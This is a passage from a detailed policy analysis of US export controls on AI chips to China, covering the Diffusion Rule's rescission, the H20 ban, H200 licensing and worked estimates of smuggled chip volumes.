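The association also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's entire limit and shut out its competitors. This is less convincing, because a large American cloud company would have had a strong incentive to get trusted status, and its chips would then not have counted toward the limit. BIS also required a firm purchase order with each application, and licenses were generally valid for only a year, which would have made hoarding harder. The association's concern about smaller cloud companies was more convincing,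 because they would have found it harder to meet the security requirements.

Another complaint was that the same chip could be counted more than once. An unfinished chip may pass through several countries for packaging and testing, and the association calculated that its TPP could count against the limit in each one. Countries with large packaging industries would then reach their limits without gaining any usable computing power. The Diffusion Rule had a manufacturing exception that kept such shipments out of the count, but the factory rule narrowed it to favor chips from approved designers, so other designers' chips could still be counted repeatedly.

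The association exaggerated when it said the rule imposed sweeping controls on consumer products. BIS had extended an existing exception to almost every country outside the arms-embargoed group. The exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers, including powerful gaming chips.

The most far-reaching objection was that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. In the short term, Huawei had little to sell them. Harithas put the company one or two generations behind Nvidia, and Huawei has since been unable to meet demand even within China. But Harithas expected middle-group countries to respond over many years, perhaps by jointly building a less advanced set of AI technologies that did not depend on Washington.

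Foreign governments also had reason to object, because the rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group, and 19 of NATO's 32 (the association says more than twenty). Poland and the Baltic states were among them, despite their strong support for American policy on Ukraine. Harithas thought BIS had put some allies in the middle group because it doubted their ability to enforce export controls. Even if most of these countries had no plans for a frontier cluster, as supporters could argue, Harithas notes that telling a country not to try is different from telling it that it probably won't win.

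Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of its effect on smuggling. It would probably have raised smugglers' buying and concealment costs and their chance of prosecution, because large buyers in Southeast Asia would have needed a license or trusted status. Unlike the October 2023 rule, it did not ban any chips that buyers in China could still lawfully purchase, but resale prices there might have risen if fewer smuggled chips got through.

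### Dropped in May 2025, removed in November 2026

Days before the May 15 deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it.

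The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that such deals could break up the system of controls and make it easier to divert chips to China. The administration had promised "much simpler" guidance, but it did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months.

In the meantime, the rule stayed on the books. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the old one still applied. BIS restated in June 2026 that sellers still needed the license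 for those subsidiaries.

In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the national limits, most of the new exceptions and the control on model weights. The same document limited the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the rule that remained, the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips and the exception for manufacturing. The separate rule for chip factories also remained, but unapproved designers had fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

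By then the government had found another way to control models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The directive covered ordinary use over the internet, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone.

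## April 2025 to 2026: the H20 ban and the H200 licenses as two tests

While the Trump administration prepared to drop the Diffusion Rule, it tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, the best AI chip that Chinese companies could still buy freely. That December it loosened the controls by agreeing to sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing power.

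If buyers turn to smugglers when they can no longer buy a chip legally, smuggling should have risen after the H20 ban in April 2025 and fallen once Chinese companies could buy the H200. Neither decision is a clean test, because a new generation of chips reached the gray market within weeks of the ban, and the Chinese government kept out most of the H200s that the US government had approved.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

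In January 2025, DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hurried to buy H20s to run the models (Brookings, *Ball game's over*, 2026). The license requirement stopped these sales in April, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off.

In July, three months into the ban, the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant the licenses. President Trump defended the decision in August by calling the H20 "obsolete". But Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, so the shortage in China continued after the American ban ended.

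### A billion dollars of smuggled chips

The best evidence on the three months after the April decision is a Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025). Wu and Olcott drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. They concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in that period. The B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought after and the easiest to find.

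Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces also sold H100s and H200s, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Nvidia AI Chips Worth $1B Slip Into China Despite U.S. Ban*. Business Today (2025) reports that one Shanghai seller, Gate of the Era, charged as much as $500,000 for a ready-built rack. Nvidia responded that it had no evidence of diversion and that smuggled products were not a viable way to build a data center, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

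The $1 billion is an estimate based on the contracts, as Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) makes clear, so nobody should read it as a sum of invoices. Epoch AI converts it into about 24,000 chips, of which it assumes 55% were B200s. Counting each B200 as 2.5 H100e and each of the others as one:

24,000 × (0.55 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 1) ≈ 44,000 H100e

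That works out at about $42,000 a chip. The number of chips could easily be wrong, but the estimate of total computing power is less sensitive to the price. If every sale were a rack of eight B200s at the top price of $500,000, the same $1 billion would buy only 16,000 chips, but they would still provide 40,000 H100e.

### Comparing the smuggled chips with the H20s

Before the ban, Chinese companies had lawfully imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of these chips at about 220,000 H100e, five times that of the chips in the Financial Times investigation. But Nvidia had sold the H20s over a much longer period. If sales were spread evenly over about 15 months, Chinese companies imported about 44,000 H100e every three months, the same amount that the smugglers delivered in three months.

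Smugglers fully replaced the H20's arithmetic speed, but not the memory speed that made it good at running models.

| | H20s, average three months before the ban | Smuggled chips, three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $3.6 billion | at least $1 billion |
| Chips | about 290,000 | about 24,000 |
| Arithmetic speed at 8 bits | 44,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e |
| Memory speed, as a number of H20s | 290,000 | 35,000–39,000 |

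(The last row uses 4,000 gigabytes a second for an H20, 8,000 for a B200 and between 3,350 and 4,800 for the other smuggled chips.)

Prices show the same split between training and running models. An H20 cost about $12,000, or $82,000 per H100e, while the smuggled chips cost about $23,000 per H100e. A company that wanted to train models therefore had a good reason to buy smuggled chips even while the H20 was legal. A company that wanted to run models had no such reason, because an H20 cost about $3 per gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with up to $8 for a smuggled B200.

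The ban should therefore have affected companies that ran models much more than companies that trained them. The chips that training companies would have wanted anyway became plentiful on the gray market.

### Other explanations for the surge

The release of Blackwell chips is the most obvious alternative explanation. Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, about a month after the H20 ban. Nvidia had more Blackwell orders than it could fill, so the distributors' suppliers had probably placed their orders before April. Training companies would have wanted B200s in May even if the H20 had stayed on sale, since a B200 has 15 times the H20's TPP.

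Some of the largest suspected schemes had also already begun. Megaspeed had been importing Nvidia chips since 2023. Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips the Financial Times saw were also part of the Supermicro case.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. In 2024, reporters described three large orders totaling 9,200 chips, so the Financial Times count of 24,000 in three months looks like a tenfold jump in the monthly rate. But that jump may mostly reflect better reporting. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, or 35,000 in an average quarter, which is more than the Financial Times found, but their estimate is a modeled total and the newspaper's count is partial. Epoch AI's figures for the ban period can't be used to measure the increase, because its model assumes that the biggest sellers could handle more chips while the ban lasted.

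Better evidence comes from July, when the US government lifted the H20 restrictions and, according to Epoch AI, demand for gray market chips seemed to fall. Smugglers had as many Blackwells to sell in July as in June, so the new chips cannot explain a drop. Some buyers apparently preferred to wait for a legal chip, even one much weaker than the smuggled alternative. Epoch AI gives no figure for the drop and does not know whether demand recovered once it became clear that H20 sales would not resume.

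The ban probably pushed some companies that ran models toward smugglers. But most of the $1 billion trade would likely have existed anyway, because it consisted of better chips that were already illegal.

### The H200 rule

Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The announcement followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the social media post quoted by ArcaMax, Trump added that 25% would "be paid to the United States of America".

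The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them into the United States, the government charges 25%, and the chips go on to China. BIS's January 2026 rule therefore offers case-by-case review only for chips shipped from the United States. Bringing the chips into the country also lets American laboratories do the required testing.

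BIS evidently set the rule's performance limits to fit two existing products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| *Limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |

The TPP limit is almost nine times the level that the H20 was designed to stay under. Unlike the October 2023 limits, the new limits also cover memory speed, so Nvidia can't make up for slower arithmetic with ever faster memory. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents Nvidia from designing another chip for China that falls just inside the limits.

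The cap on shipments to China and Macau, half of what American users have received, is measured in the TPP of each product. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the think tank IFP, estimates the result. Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, and roughly 75% of them were in the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 787,500 chips

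The same calculation gives about 29,600 MI325X chips. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so the true ceiling for both chips together could be as high as a million. The ceiling will not rise much further, because American customers now buy newer chips.

### Checks on the customers

The text of the rule in the Federal Register (2026) describes what a seller has to find out about its Chinese customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe the physical security of the site. If the customer rents out computing power, the seller must also:

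- explain how the customer will screen its own users
- list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea
- verify that the customer won't pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees

The independent laboratory needs to test only a sample from each shipment, and it must have no financial stake in the deal.

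The laboratory can establish that a chip is an H200 and performs as the seller described, but not who uses it a year later. BIS may check the seller's statements by any method it considers appropriate. However, the seller gets most of its information from the customer, and Chinese data centers are difficult for American officials to inspect.

### When chips for China displace chips for Americans

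A seller must also certify that its exports won't delay American orders or use up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve American users. BIS did not say how it would check this. The Institute for Progress proposes a method that treats chips already in stock separately from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

For chips in stock, it found little public evidence of harm to American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwells.

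Reported prices don't settle whether H200 sales to China take chips from American buyers. Chinese customers were reportedly offered H200s for about $27,000, while online sellers in the United States asked $30,000 to $34,000. An American company that would have paid $27,000 but never got the offer has arguably lost a chip to China. But some large customers reportedly pay as little as $17,000, so the Chinese price may be a markup. Only Nvidia's private order books could resolve the question, and the think tank urges BIS to ask for them.

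The case is much clearer for newly made chips. Making an H200 takes three scarce inputs that newer AI chips also need.

| Input | What the H200 shares with newer chips | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 85–90% of the equipment TSMC uses for its newest AI chips | Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer process was three times capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | The same memory stacks as the B200 | All three major suppliers had sold out for the year |
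| Advanced packaging | The same type as Google's TPUv7, and some equipment with Blackwells | Sold out until at least the middle of the year |

The H200 and B200 compete most directly for memory, because Nvidia can put the same stack in either chip without asking a supplier to change anything. Wafers take longer to redirect, because TSMC would have to convert production lines. Nvidia has reportedly relied mainly on Amkor, an American company, to package the H200s for China, which frees some of TSMC's packaging capacity.

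An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight. If memory is the limit, each H200 therefore costs 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. The Institute for Progress rates a B200 at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 at 1,979 trillion:

0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

For every unit of computing power that China gains, American customers lose 1.7. Against Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, the loss is almost 2.6.

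The ratio of 1.7 is an upper estimate for the B200. It holds only if memory is the scarcest input and suppliers can't increase memory output at all. A B200 contains two large pieces of processor silicon, each about the size of the single piece in an H200. If wafers were the limit instead, making an H200 would displace half a B200, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1, which means American customers would still lose slightly more than China gained.

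Nvidia's behavior in early 2026 supports the basic argument. It made about 250,000 new H200s, then reportedly stopped in early March while it waited for Chinese approval and shifted the capacity to next-generation chips for American customers. It later said it was restarting production for China. If memory supply limited production, those H200s could have delayed as many as 187,500 B200s. It is hard to see how a seller could truthfully certify that newly made H200s take no supply from American users.

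### The argument over selling

One argument for selling H200s to China is that it would reduce smuggling. When the A800 and H800 were legal, few Chinese companies bought smuggled chips. A smuggled B200 has 15 times the TPP of an H20 but only 2.3 times that of an H200, so a buyer who can get H200s legally has much less to gain from smuggling. Legal chips also come with a warranty and support from technicians.

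By 2025 smugglers had already largely shifted to Blackwells, which remain illegal, so the usual reply that they would do so matters less than the number of H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million H200s by January 2026, about twice the highest estimate of what the rule allows. Even if every permitted chip arrived, many buyers would still be short of chips, and the gap between the H200 and the newest chips would widen each year, as it did with the H20.

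The administration's other main argument concerned Huawei. According to Brookings, the administration wanted to get Chinese companies "hooked" on older Nvidia chips so that they would not develop good ones of their own. Huang had long made the same argument on commercial grounds. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

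Opponents answer that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so American chips would not take sales from it. That argument is convincing for the next year or two, but it leaves out software, which Huawei can improve only if many developers use its chips. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large H200 purchases could slow that improvement and revive China's dependence on an American product. Chinese officials seem to agree, since they have turned down a great deal of computing power to avoid this. Their refusal also means the strategy could work only if Beijing allowed the purchases.

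The main argument against selling H200s to China is the amount of computing power they would add. The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as domestic factories could produce in 2026. That ratio depends heavily on Huawei's output, and falls to about 1.1 with Epoch AI's higher figure for Huawei of 880,000 H100 equivalents. Even then, the H200s would more than double China's new supply, and they would be far better for training than domestic chips.

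Supporters of the sales can reply that the United States would stay well ahead. The H200 was one generation old when Trump approved it, and the cap is half the number of H200s that American users had received before they mostly stopped buying them. A million H100e is roughly equal to one Colossus 2. But American companies divide their chips among several competing developers and millions of customers, and Chinese companies could train a few very good models with a much smaller total.

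Many in Congress opposed the sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a hearing that January doubted China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that the bill would limit the president's options in dealing with China.

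### How many H200s Washington approved

Officials approved far more H200s than one might expect from the debate in Congress. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The House committee released these totals in November 2026.

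That is already close to the rule's estimated ceiling of between 817,000 and a million for both chips, and more than the 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock. Even if the approvals included 29,600 AMD chips, Nvidia would have had to make roughly 150,000 new H200s to fill the rest, and those are the chips most likely to have displaced American orders.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the total. McGuire, the former official who wrote the CFR analysis of Huawei, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's definition of a military user, so these approvals did not necessarily break the January rule.

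### How many China let in

Few of the approved chips reached China. By mid-May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s, but Chinese authorities had not let any of them take delivery. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July there had been "minimal exports". A month later, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

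By then China was issuing its own import licenses, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) says these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Ten companies with 90,000 chips each would need about 1.35 gigawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the rate at xAI's first Colossus site.

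The largest figure for actual sales comes from Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If each brought in $27,000:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

This fits the other reports reasonably well, since ten companies with 10,000 chips each would have 100,000. It amounts to about a tenth of the approvals. The money was minor for Nvidia, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it announced for the quarter.

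On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and expected no such sales in the next quarter. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and Congress was pressing the administration over smuggling cases that had gone unpunished. Nvidia itself decided to halt the sales, so the January rule stayed in force.

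### Why China limited its purchases

Brookings gives four reasons for China's reluctance. Officials want to build up domestic chipmakers, even if AI developers suffer for a while. They expect Washington to cut off the H200 as it cut off the H20. They believe Chinese companies can manage with domestic chips, and they care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

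The commentary compares the first reason with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. The authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years while the local network, UnionPay, improved. Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction there until 2024. The comparison is useful but limited, because Chinese chipmakers need machines that foreign governments refuse to sell, and a payment network does not.

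The weakest of the four reasons is the claim that Chinese companies don't need American chips. Sellers would hardly have asked to ship 3.4 million chips without strong interest from customers, and Brookings itself says that Chinese AI companies would be delighted to have more American chips. Its June claim that American companies had "exactly zero" share of the Chinese AI chip market also proved premature, though only for a few months.

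Chinese companies may have been willing to do without H200s because they could get computing power in other ways. Until November 2026 they could rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and they could still buy smuggled servers on the gray market.

### Whether smuggling fell

Nobody has published a reliable count of chips smuggled in 2026. In April, after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, the chairs of two House committees described smuggling as a continuing part of China's strategy (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). No licensed H200s had been delivered by then, so the licenses could not yet have affected smuggling.

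Prices are the best available evidence for the months that followed. The asking price of a smuggled B300 server in China more than doubled between April and October, to about $125,000 for each H100e, while a lawful H200 provided the same computing power for $27,000. If lawful H200s had satisfied many buyers, smuggled servers should have become cheaper from August.

The B300 has advantages in memory and energy use, and brokers' asking prices were higher than what buyers paid, but no company would pay close to four times as much for a B300 if it could order as many H200s as it wanted. The import limits kept the cheaper H200s scarce, and smaller companies had little chance of getting any.

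After the American crackdown and the customs freeze, smugglers may well have moved fewer chips in late 2026 than a year earlier, even though prices were high. If so, enforcement explains the drop much better than the licenses do, because the licenses would have pushed prices down.

So few lawful H200 sales took place that they provide little evidence about whether such sales can displace smuggling. The 89,000 chips sold in the autumn have about 13% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. A fair test would have required several hundred thousand H200s on the mainland, available to the kind of company that buys from brokers.

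## April 2026: how the number of smuggled chips was estimated

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so every total comes from a model. In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents. This covers chips that entered China in breach of US rules by the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so Epoch AI sees about a 5% chance that the true figure is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

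Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One calculation starts from cases in which someone allegedly diverted chips outside China, and the other from the volume sold by sellers inside China. Every smuggled chip should be diverted and then sold, so the two totals ought to agree. Each calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain number, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

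### From allegations to a total

The diversion side of the estimate uses indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The allegations against Supermicro employees and Megaspeed account for 252,000 H100 equivalents, or 89% of the total.

Some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case did, because an indictment is fairly strong evidence. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is a gap in press reports between chips imported and chips counted, it allows anything from none to all 50,000. It then takes about 20% off the whole list for false or exaggerated claims. With the midpoint for each of the two big cases, this gives:

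(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.50 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.80 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that becomes public. This detection rate affects the answer more than anything else.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total implied by all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total implied after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
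| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. It was influenced by studies of tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33%. Epoch AI considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the paperwork. The Supermicro case supports this, since one indictment exposed half of all the computing power on the list. But BIS has so few officers in Southeast Asia that it probably misses much of the smuggling there.

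A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate depend on when someone calculates it. Before the Supermicro indictment, the list would have been half as long, so dividing by 25% would have given half the total, even though smugglers had moved just as many chips.

Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The footnote also gives a median of 24.5%, which fits the narrower range. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for the number of sellers, and if it did the same here, the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

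√(0.10 × 0.60) = 24.5%

√(0.10 × 0.80) = 28.3%

The model's input was therefore probably 10% to 60%, but the published result makes this less certain. The diversion side has a median of 530,000 H100e, and getting there from 153,000 requires a detection rate of 29%, which is closer to the median for the wider range. Epoch AI may instead have discounted individual cases more heavily than the midpoints used here. Both ranges start at 10%, so the choice between them mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

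### From sellers to a total

The resale side multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI took both ranges from Grunewald and Fist, the two researchers behind the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips. They started from the roughly 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal found and assumed that the true number could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. They assumed that an average seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Taking the middle of each range in the same way as for the detection rate:

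√(38 × 150) × √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The estimate of 1,565 chips a year per seller is almost eight times the average in news reports, which Grunewald and Fist put at about 200. They had reason to go higher, because reporters also found single orders of 2,000 chips or more, and larger operations are better at avoiding reporters. But 75 sellers with 200 chips each would have moved only 15,000 chips in the year, so most of the estimated total consists of large sales that nobody has documented.

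Epoch AI also had to decide how closely sellers' volumes vary together. If all sellers sold the same amount, 75 of them could sell anywhere from 15,000 to 900,000 chips in total. If each seller's volume were independent, large and small volumes would mostly cancel out, and the total would nearly always be within about a third of 200,000. Epoch AI considered the first range too wide and the second too narrow, so in its model, market conditions affect all sellers together, but each seller's volume also varies independently.

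Fewer reports covered the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200. It also estimated that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, while companies arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 to include the rest adds 22% to the total. The resale side comes to about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined figure is close to the higher one

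Epoch AI averaged the estimates from the two sides, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The published median is 660,000, higher than the figure of around 600,000 one would expect from a weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000.

The difference arises because Epoch AI averaged the individual random draws instead of the two medians. Suppose each side has three equally likely values of 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million. The median of each side is 500,000. Pairing every value on one side with every value on the other gives nine averages, whose median is 650,000. This is higher because the high value is much further from 500,000 than the low value is, so it raises the averages that include it by more than the low value reduces them.

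Epoch AI's two distributions have the same lopsided shape. Epoch AI does not specify how it weighted them, but if both are lognormal and the draws are independent, weights of 60% for diversion and 40% for resale would give a median of about 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.5 million, which almost exactly matches its result.

Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme draw from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary one from the other. This is reasonable only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. The three large brokers' orders reported in 2024 appear on both lists, and some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. A more cautious method would pick one of the two models at random for each draw. With the same weights, this gives a median of about 590,000 and a range of 190,000 to 1.9 million.

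The low end of the published range therefore looks too high. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its interval leaves a slightly more than 5% chance that it doesn't.

### How far the other estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 has a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000 chips. It includes both the sellers and the route through Asian cloud companies that was described in the 2023 forecast. For that route, Grunewald and Fist assumed between one and ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give about 63,000 chips. But they thought there was only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024 in addition to the sellers, so the route adds little to the median. They also warn that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated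 the difficulties.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100e. This is the sum of the CNAS figure of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025 from ChinaTalk's own simulation. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but it covers all of 2025 and discusses the Supermicro case.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
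|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |

(Most of these figures are from Epoch AI's comparison, which gives the CNAS median as 136,000 chips instead of the published 140,000.)

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. ChinaTalk counted every chip from 2024 as one H100e. Epoch AI assumed fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS did, and more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk did.

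All three medians are within a factor of two of each other, but for 2024 this is hardly any confirmation, because ChinaTalk copied the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale side uses the same number of sellers and the same volumes. If the Wall Street Journal had found 35 distributors instead of 70, all three estimates would probably have been lower.

The estimates for 2025 are based on more evidence, but they again share most of it. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro case. The Supermicro news alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate depends least on CNAS because it starts from named cases, though its detection rate is still a judgment.

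Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide the servers' destination when they leave Malaysia, but much less reason to hide their origin when they reach China, where selling them is legal.

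If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would equal 140,000 to 180,000 H100e. The lower figure uses the average gray market price in the Financial Times investigation, and the higher one uses the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. This single route would then account for about a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. But it makes a total of only a few tens of thousands of smuggled chips hard to believe.

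C4ADS says its count of diverted chips almost certainly understates the true volume, because it covers only six months of government records and includes only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and trade data.

People who repeat these estimates tend to leave out the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, mentions an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 without giving a range. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips for the same two years, with a 90% interval of 211,000 to almost 1.1 million.

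### More chips and better chips

According to Epoch AI, smugglers moved 1.7 times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024, but three times as much computing power. The average smuggled chip therefore became 1.8 times as powerful:

480,000 ÷ 159,000 ≈ 3.0 = 1.66 × 1.82

On a multiplicative scale, newer chips account for slightly more than half of the growth, since ln(1.82) ÷ ln(3.02) is about 54%. The growth is harder to divide up when measured in H100e. Smuggling 2024's number of chips with 2025's mix would have added about 131,000 H100e, and smuggling 2025's number with 2024's mix would have added about 104,000. The remaining 86,000 comes from having more chips and better chips at the same time.

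The evidence for better chips is stronger. The Financial Times found B200s widely on sale, prosecutors describe shipments of them from April 2025, and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites seem to be mostly Blackwells. Epoch AI's assumption that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells fits this evidence. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e and each of the other chips as one, the average is 1.75 H100e per chip, close to the 1.71 in Epoch AI's results.

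The rise in the number of chips is much less certain. The 90% ranges, 66,000 to 440,000 for 2024 and 110,000 to 751,000 for 2025, overlap enough to be consistent with no increase. Comparing Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 with ChinaTalk's for 2025 gives a similar rise, by a factor of 1.6, but these figures share too much evidence with Epoch AI's estimate to add much support.

### The H20 ban is built into the model

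Part of the increase also comes from an assumption about the H20 ban. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI raised the upper end of its range for how many chips a seller could move, to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era, the reseller in the Financial Times investigation. Under the raised range, about one seller in a hundred would exceed a rate of 40,000 chips a year. Under the usual range, the same share would exceed about 17,600 a year if volumes are lognormal.

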